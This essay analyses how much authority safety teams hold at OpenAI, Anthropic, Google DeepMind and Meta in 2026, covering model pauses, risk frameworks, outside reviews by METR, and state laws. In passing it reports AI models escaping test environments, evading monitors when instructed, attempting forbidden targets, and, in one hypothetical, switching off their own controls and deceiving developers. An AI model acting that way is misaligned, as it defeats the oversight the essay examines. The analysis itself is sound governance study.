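There were two slowdowns with different causes. OpenAI connects the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee told a security conference earlier that week that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. The company had therefore begun to slow down before it announced its conclusion about Astra, so the rule on critical abilities cannot explain everything it did.

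The restrictions on Astra are easier to trace to that rule. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt the model's development until the company has specified suitable safeguards and security standards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats the definition almost word for word. Axios reports that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development. A White House official used the word "voluntarily" only about OpenAI's decision to tell the government.

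OpenAI paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new requirements and let other work continue. It could defend this by saying it had not yet concluded that Astra was critical, only that it might be. That defence is rather weak, because OpenAI wrote in May that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. A better defence is that the rule requires a halt only until the standards exist. But the published framework described detailed security controls only for the level below critical, so during the pause OpenAI was still writing part of the standard that was supposed to end it.

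The company had also expected, though not promised, to revise the framework before any model reached the critical level. On August 18 it still described that revision as future work. Rules written in advance, without the pressure of a finished model ready for release, are harder to bend.

According to OpenAI's documents, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and can handle urgent cases quickly. The chief executive, or a person he chooses, makes the final decision and can act without waiting for the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

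Who decided on the August pause is not public. OpenAI's posts use "we" throughout without specifying whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the pause, whether anyone opposed it, or whether the board's committee took part. TNW made the same point that month. It is also unclear whether the people who assessed Astra's abilities belonged to the Preparedness team, which had supposedly ended a week earlier.

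The slowdown is still evidence against the critics' strongest possible claim, that the July and August changes removed all safety influence at OpenAI. The tests on Astra were preliminary, so the company could have asked for more before saying anything, but it announced its conclusion the next day. However, OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Its own models had just carried out an embarrassing attack, and the US government was working on a process for evaluating models before release.

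Drafting the framework may have given people more influence over the outcome than attending any meeting in August 2026. The framework had defined the critical level 16 months earlier, when no OpenAI model was near it and no launch depended on the definition. David Robinson led the drafting of the current version, according to 龙. An organization chart from August 2026 would not show his contribution.

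OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the pause was announced. *Path to Astra* (2026) justifies the release with test results. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. This was awkward to publish just before selling the model, which suggests that safety staff could at least get bad news into the launch documents. The disclosure does not show whether anyone argued for a longer delay.

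### What has changed since September

In late September OpenAI proposed a further restriction on its own research in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any major run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI had paused in the summer. This documentation is modeled on the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the aviation and nuclear industries use to show that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on the framework that would make the practice a rule.

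On October 2 the Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Achiam, the former chief futurist, replied that the type of information mattered a great deal, and that OpenAI had not disclosed enough to justify such a serious step. He accepted that safety researchers should not be free to reveal technical secrets. The dismissals would have little bearing on safety if the three had passed on trade secrets, but if the researchers had shared evidence of a danger, other specialists would have good reason to worry about their own jobs.

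Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned the next day with an essay in The Atlantic. He thinks the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection to the company's habit of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear. He argues that this practice guarantees occasional failures, which grow as models become more capable. He repeated his criticism of the culture in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

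Some people online suggested that departing employees like Robinson should have to reveal how many shares they own and how many they have sold. This would help readers judge their criticism, which is more believable from someone who still holds many shares, and so loses money if it harms the company, than from someone who has already sold them and risks less by leaving dramatically. The larger problem with relying on people who leave is that satisfied specialists, and dissatisfied ones who stay, rarely write essays about their jobs.

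Robinson criticizes OpenAI's culture and thinks that better rules would not be enough. He had written much of the rule that OpenAI applied in August and had seen the company apply it. He left two months later because he still thought the company was not careful enough.

In November OpenAI added ways to check and interrupt its own work. Its *Safety* page lists Control Room, which it describes as a new way to track and stop AI workloads. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest, discussions with employees and publication. Because these changes concern tools and outside checks more than reporting lines, they may affect decisions without changing the organization chart.

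### Testing the six predictions

Safety specialists who share a boss and rewards with the people they check can be expected to raise fewer serious objections over time. At OpenAI, the decline should become visible some time after the change in July 2026. The company's conclusion about Astra did not suggest that staff were timid, but it came only a few weeks after the change, too soon to test a prediction of gradual decline. Many employees also owned shares long before July, so they already shared an interest in the company's value. The evidence needed to test the prediction probably exists, because OpenAI's framework requires it to document the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's reasoning. Someone with access could count the serious objections before and after the change.

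If, as predicted, a distinct unit is ignored unless it takes part in joint decisions, we would expect the opposite benefit from the same merger. This prediction fits the earlier teams fairly well. Superalignment studied future systems and AGI Readiness advised executives on policy, so neither had an obvious place in launch decisions. Preparedness had one through its reports to the Safety Advisory Group, and it lasted longer. But survival is a poor measure of influence, and three teams with different subjects are too few for a fair comparison.

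Both predictions about the merger could be right. Suppose OpenAI's safety staff raised 20 serious objections a year before the merger and changed 4 decisions, and now raise 8 and change 6. They now have more influence by the usual measure, the number of decisions changed, and nearly every objection gets a serious hearing. But whether the company is safer depends on the 12 objections that nobody raised, so evaluators need to count objections as well as changed decisions.

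Knowledge should protect a unit's influence for longer than rank does. Superalignment's history partly supports this prediction, since the team did not secure its computing power even with the chief scientist, Sutskever, as a leader. But Sutskever had voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. The team may have lost a political fight that had little to do with the value of its work. Its members were also experts, and their knowledge did not protect the team's influence either. OpenAI's testing of dangerous abilities is a better example, because it continued after the reported end of the team that had done it. The prediction gains support if OpenAI later needs those same testers to interpret a strange result and waits for them. If any engineer can run the tests, OpenAI can keep using the specialists' knowledge after they have lost their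 influence.

The events of August 2026 give the clearest support for the idea that a unit gains influence when it resolves an uncertainty that blocks core work. Researchers could not resume many of their experiments until these met new security requirements. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it. Whoever judges whether experiments and models meet these standards now controls approvals that researchers need every week. The change followed a new hazard while Altman remained chief executive, which favours strategic contingencies theory over Child's view that leaders decide which uncertainties matter. This support is limited because OpenAI's leaders had approved the framework that made the hazard matter.

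Security engineers, rather than the safety teams, may have gained the influence, because most of the August requirements concerned isolated networks, restricted access and monitoring. The theory also implies that the gain will fade as the work becomes routine. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, and the outside assessors may offer a second source of judgement. A good test would be whether a specialist can delay the next model that passes the automated checks but still worries her. If she can, her influence rests on more than control of the checks.

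No public evidence tests the prediction that when someone reports to two managers, the one who seems to control pay and promotion prevails. OpenAI's statement describes a single reporting line from each risk lead to Jain. The Financial Times describes senior staff inside existing teams, who could also report to a second manager. It would help to know who writes the cybersecurity lead's performance review, and whose advice she followed the last time two managers disagreed.

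Fast growth should weaken a central safety unit unless its connections to the rest of the company grow too. OpenAI had one AGI safety specialist for every 26 employees around the start of 2024 and one for every 106 by the autumn, based on Kokotajlo's figures and the company's headcount. The dates do not match exactly, and some work had moved to other teams, so the true change was probably smaller. The merger with research could be a sensible response, since it places specialists closer to a growing number of developers, but frequent reorganizations work against it. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among the company's longest-serving employees. To find out whether the safety unit's connections had kept up with growth, OpenAI could pick 20 recent experiments at random and check when a safety specialist first heard of each one.

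## Safety authority at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

At OpenAI, the chief executive can launch a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's policy requires a second person to approve, Google DeepMind takes its most capable models to councils of senior staff, and Meta leaves the decision to senior managers. The Anthropic column below follows the company's policy of July 2026. The Google DeepMind and Meta columns follow company documents published by 2025, which may have changed since.

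| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a model's risks | Internal experts on each kind of risk | Its developers, and testers outside their team | Internal researchers, sometimes with outside experts |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Councils approve the response when a model nears a danger threshold | Senior managers |
| Who could overrule them | The board, which usually hears afterwards | Presumably Google's top management | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most shareholder votes |

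### Two approvals at Anthropic

Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues look for weak points in it. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and launches. A specialist's objection can therefore still reach the people who decide, even if it doesn't change the draft.

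The officer also approves individual development and launch decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, and decides what the policy means when it is unclear. This power to interpret may matter more than it seems, because a rule has no effect until somebody decides that it applies. Read literally, the policy requires the chief executive and the officer to agree on a launch, which gives the officer a veto, but it does not specify who prevails if the chief executive wants to launch and the officer refuses. No refusal by the officer is publicly known.

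Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a much more capable model, but its full risk reports are not timed to launches and often cover models already on sale. The 2025 trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed models that the company had deployed by that summer. It was published in late October, along with a review by two named Anthropic colleagues and another by an outside group. Naming the internal reviewers makes disagreement easier to trace, but their review came too late to delay those models.

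The officer's independence depends partly on who holds the post. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a 2024 announcement, named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, to succeed Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Model developers could hardly ignore either man. But a chief science officer has to check research that he helps to lead and wants to succeed, rather like the NASA division chief who assessed his own activities.

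Suppose the chief executive and the officer would each refuse half of the launches that ought to be refused. If they judge independently, requiring both approvals blocks 75% of these launches. If they think so much alike that they always agree, it blocks only 50%, and the second approval adds nothing. Lawrence and Lorsch's argument for differentiation between departments also applies to two people.

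The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors, are above the two executives. Both receive the risk report after the executives have approved it. According to Anthropic's policy change log, the trust has been able to request an outside review since April 2026, and it must approve the reviewers. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share filing, concludes that the founders will keep control through a special share and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

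The board and the trust have to approve a report in advance only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models make its own contribution to the danger small. An extra check is sensible here because a company in a race will find that argument tempting.

In February 2026, though, Anthropic also dropped the policy's commitment to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development. That reasoning is respectable, but a safety specialist who could once say that the policy forbade a launch may now have to persuade two executives that the launch is a bad idea. Anthropic still says it would strongly consider a pause, and it promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot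 make a strong case that the risk is contained.

At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full risk report. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board receives a quarterly update on these breach reports. The number and outcomes of such reports would be one of the better measures of influence at any AI company, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish them.

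### What METR found when it checked

Approval rights are of little use if the approvers are misinformed about the risk, and Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 suggests that this can happen. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, notes that the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, which had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap led Anthropic to take a less favourable view of its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks. An officer who approved a launch during those months because of the filters would have relied on protection that was partly missing.

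The company also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Staff could evidently put bad news into an official document, which is a modest sign of influence. It is harder for people inside the company to judge whether the rating should have been higher still.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the report's methods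 would detect a higher risk if there were one.

That doubt matters because executives can learn little from an assessment that nearly always gives the same answer. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks the risk is equally likely to be low or high. If the assessment would come out "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high, a "low" result should raise her confidence that the risk is low only from 50% to 60%.

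The review is useful evidence despite its limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Examples in the internal report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November METR had wider access and disagreed with Anthropic a second time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic's policy defines its threshold for automated research partly by whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because AI is doing the research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development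 amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on the same day that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

Once Anthropic concludes that its models have crossed the policy's threshold, it must obtain a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. The people who judge whether progress has doubled therefore help decide how closely outsiders will check them. NASA's shuttle program had similar discretion when it recorded a loss of foam as an "action" instead of an anomaly.

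Outsiders cannot easily settle the question themselves. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers. That concern is legitimate, and METR could at least describe what was missing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees a deeper problem in how seldom companies make claims about risk in a standard form that anyone could verify.

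METR's reviews probably strengthened Anthropic's internal safety unit, even though an outside evaluator could have served as a substitute for it, because METR wanted more evidence than Anthropic had produced. An employee who had been asking for better monitoring could now cite an evaluator that the company had invited in and could not easily dismiss. If the evaluator's standards had been lower, product managers could have cited its reviews instead.

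### Who delayed Anthropic's next model?

Almost six weeks after METR's first review, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security, and used the time from November to January mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision.

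Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and restricted its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. It paused the release because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models required, according to a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

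The release pause is the best evidence that safety staff influenced a decision. Amodei, the chief executive, is unlikely to have tested the classifiers himself, so someone else probably concluded that they fell short. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the testers had real authority if Amodei acted on a finding he could not check. But Anthropic has not said who recommended the pause, or whether the testers wanted it to last longer.

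The training delay looks more like the chief executive's own choice. In September, Amodei (2026) had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his thinking had changed over the previous few months and that he was now convinced the industry must slow down. This fits Child's view that a department's power depends on what its leaders choose to worry about.

Amodei's use of the first person doesn't show whether Anthropic's safety staff influenced his view, since people normally use it in essays under their own name. When a safety unit succeeds by changing the chief executive's mind, the chief executive will get the credit in the record. Amodei's alignment researchers may have spent the summer persuading him. They also had new evidence to use, because Anthropic had reported slowing some of its reinforcement learning after a series of misalignment incidents, according to Cotra.

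Internal messages from October could show which account is correct. If the security team had asked for twelve weeks and Amodei granted six, the team influenced the decision but only partly persuaded him. If the team first heard of the delay from Amodei, the decision was his, though it still gave the team time it needed. Neither account has been publicly confirmed. They call for different advice because a unit that depends on Amodei's convictions could lose its influence when he leaves or changes his mind again.

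Some readers doubted that the delay set the company back much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when a delay would be awkward to explain to new shareholders. Mowshowitz had taken the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless its competitors did, so the delay went further than he had reason to expect.

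Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the training delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. But the estimate captures little of what safety staff gain from the delay. A security team still gets six extra weeks to prepare protections for a new set of weights before they exist, however quickly the researchers advance in the meantime.

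After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research on making models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more than the training delay if the company continues the practice. In his model, such a wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei suggests that legislation set the wait at 60 to 90 days.

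Whether the 14 days give a safety unit any influence depends on what must happen before use begins. If use begins automatically after the wait, a specialist who finds something strange on day 13 has one day to prove that it is dangerous, much as NASA's engineers had to prove a "mandatory need" for pictures of the wing. The researchers have a reason to help her finish her checks if they can't begin use until she is satisfied. Published accounts of the experiment give the length of the wait but not who may extend it.

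The training delay still faces a clearer test. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would postpone the run further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company's largest project then depends on a judgement about alignment and security. Under strategic contingencies theory, handling that kind of uncertainty should bring power. If the alignment researchers say they need three more weeks, everyone else will have to wait or overrule them.

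Amodei also says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that competitors took an interest in these practices once candidates began to mention them. Good researchers are scarce, so a safety unit that helps to attract them can gain influence by controlling a resource in Salancik and Pfeffer's sense. But applicants can judge only what they can see, so this source of influence favours practices that make good announcements.

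### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind spreads authority more widely. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 sets alert thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches one, the company draws up a response plan for approval by bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. In April 2025, DeepMind said that co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, and that Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who directed DeepMind's responsibility work, led the Responsibility and Safety Council.

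These councils resemble integrators more than specialist units. They bring together senior people from different parts of the company to make a decision that testers have prepared. That should help objections reach someone with the rank to act on them. But the framework introduces the councils with "such as", so it doesn't specify which one decides in a given case. A product head who expected trouble from one council might prefer to deal with another, and a specialist who disagreed would need to know whom to approach.

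Google's reports on its Gemini models say that the developers test a model as they build it, and people outside their team run further "assurance" tests for those who review the release. The outside testers share their general findings with the developers but withhold the questions, so the developers cannot train the model to pass. This keeps the testers separate from the developers but still in contact with them. It also makes the testers harder to replace than a team whose test any engineer can run.

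The threshold system has led to at least some action. According to its August 2025 model card, a summary of its abilities and risks, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google released the model with additional safeguards. The framework probably made those safeguards harder to skip, although the developers might have added them without any council.

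In March of that year, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" and published the model card about three weeks later. Testers may well have finished their work before the release. But if "experimental" models face lighter requirements, whoever chooses the label has some of the power that the rules gave to the councils. Berg's loan officers had similar power when they entered an applicant's details.

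In August 2024, the alignment researchers Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan described how their work fit into Google DeepMind. Their AGI Safety and Alignment team studied longer-term problems and tested models for dangerous capabilities. A sister team, Gemini Safety, trained the current models to behave safely. Dragan led the organization that included both teams, so a researcher with a useful method could take it to colleagues who worked on the product every day, had the same boss and used many of the same terms.

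Shah and his colleagues mainly summarize research, so their account is better evidence of contact with the Gemini work than of power over it. They also had good reason to describe the working relationship in friendly terms, because they depended on it. A safety method that makes a model more pleasant to use may spread easily through such contact, but someone still has to insist on a method that delays a release.

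### Meta's automated reviews

In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most changes before launch, so the plan would replace much of a staff unit's work. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet. Humans would still review a feature if it posed new kinds of risk or the team asked them to.

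Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. Such automation is a reasonable way to handle thousands of small changes, and it could free reviewers for the serious ones. But the documents NPR saw suggested that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

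In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organization. According to press reports of an internal memo, its chief compliance and privacy officer told staff that automation had made reviews more consistent and reliable, so the company needed fewer people in some roles. A spokesperson said the restructuring reflected the program's maturity. The cuts are a close modern example of Crozier's account of experts who turn their knowledge into rules, because the reviewers' past decisions had become the standard that made many of them unnecessary.

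When a reviewer's approval was compulsory, a product manager had to explain a feature to someone with different goals, and might drop a weak idea before the meeting. Now the manager fills in a form, which contains only the questions its designers thought of, and often decides whether to involve a human reviewer. An audit can catch a false answer, but only after the feature has reached users.

Compulsory approval had not always worked either. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, so this publicly known change of decision was prompted by a journalist and not by the specialists who had approved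 the rules.

Neither case concerned the catastrophic risks of Meta's most capable models. For those risks, Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 relied on researchers' assessments and review by senior decision-makers. Meta said it would not release a model it judged high-risk until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. The people who review ordinary features may have quite different standing in the company from those who assess these models.

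Outsiders have had some access at both Google and Meta, which joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a trial described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The trial assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents working inside the four companies. CyberScoop reports that models from all four escaped internal test environments the following summer. Safety staff at each company could therefore point to a hazard their managers had seen for themselves, and so avoid the usual difficulty of proving that a prevented accident had been likely.

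### How state laws could shift influence

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law requires a company to get state approval before launching a model.

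The New York deadline could give safety specialists influence. Suppose a monitoring system reports at six on a Friday evening that a model has switched off one of its own controls. The company may have until six on Monday evening to decide whether to tell the state. SB 53's definition of a critical incident includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, so the decision may depend on whether the model was deceptive or made a mistake. The company would need someone who understands the model to read the logs, as well as a lawyer to explain the definition.

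Here the law would create what Crozier and Friedberg called an artificial uncertainty, because executives would urgently need an answer that few people can give. Executives would also have a reason to hire such people before they need the answer, and to let them see the company's most sensitive work.

A published framework can help in a similar way. If it promises a test before launch, a specialist who says that nobody has run the test is warning of a breach of the law as well as a danger. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious risks, which should reduce the personal risk of giving such a warning. Bad publicity and lost customers are probably greater threats to a company than the fines, since a company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in New York's $1 million maximum for a first violation in under 18 hours.

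However, lawyers could gain more influence than safety staff, because executives may care more about whether the company is liable than about what the model did. The legal department assesses liability, drafts the report and speaks to the regulator. It also has a reason to make the framework vague, since a promise to run "appropriate tests" is harder to break than a promise to run 40 named ones. But a vague promise gives the safety specialist no specific commitment to cite when a product head wants to skip a test.

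Anthropic's safety policy uses its own definition of catastrophic risk and leaves the definitions in laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance frameworks. This separation might protect safety specialists by letting them write candidly about danger without arguing over statutory terms. It might also leave them with less say over the compliance frameworks, which have legal force, than over the policy.

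Meta's history suggests that safety staff will have to defend any influence they gain. A 2019 order from the US Federal Trade Commission required the company to review the privacy risks of new products, which made its reviewers necessary to every launch. The duty to review remained in 2025, but Meta found that software could do much of the work. An AI company could likewise automate its incident reports by having a model read the logs and a lawyer approve the text. A safety specialist would then keep her influence only if the company needed her even when the model flagged nothing to report and the lawyer agreed.
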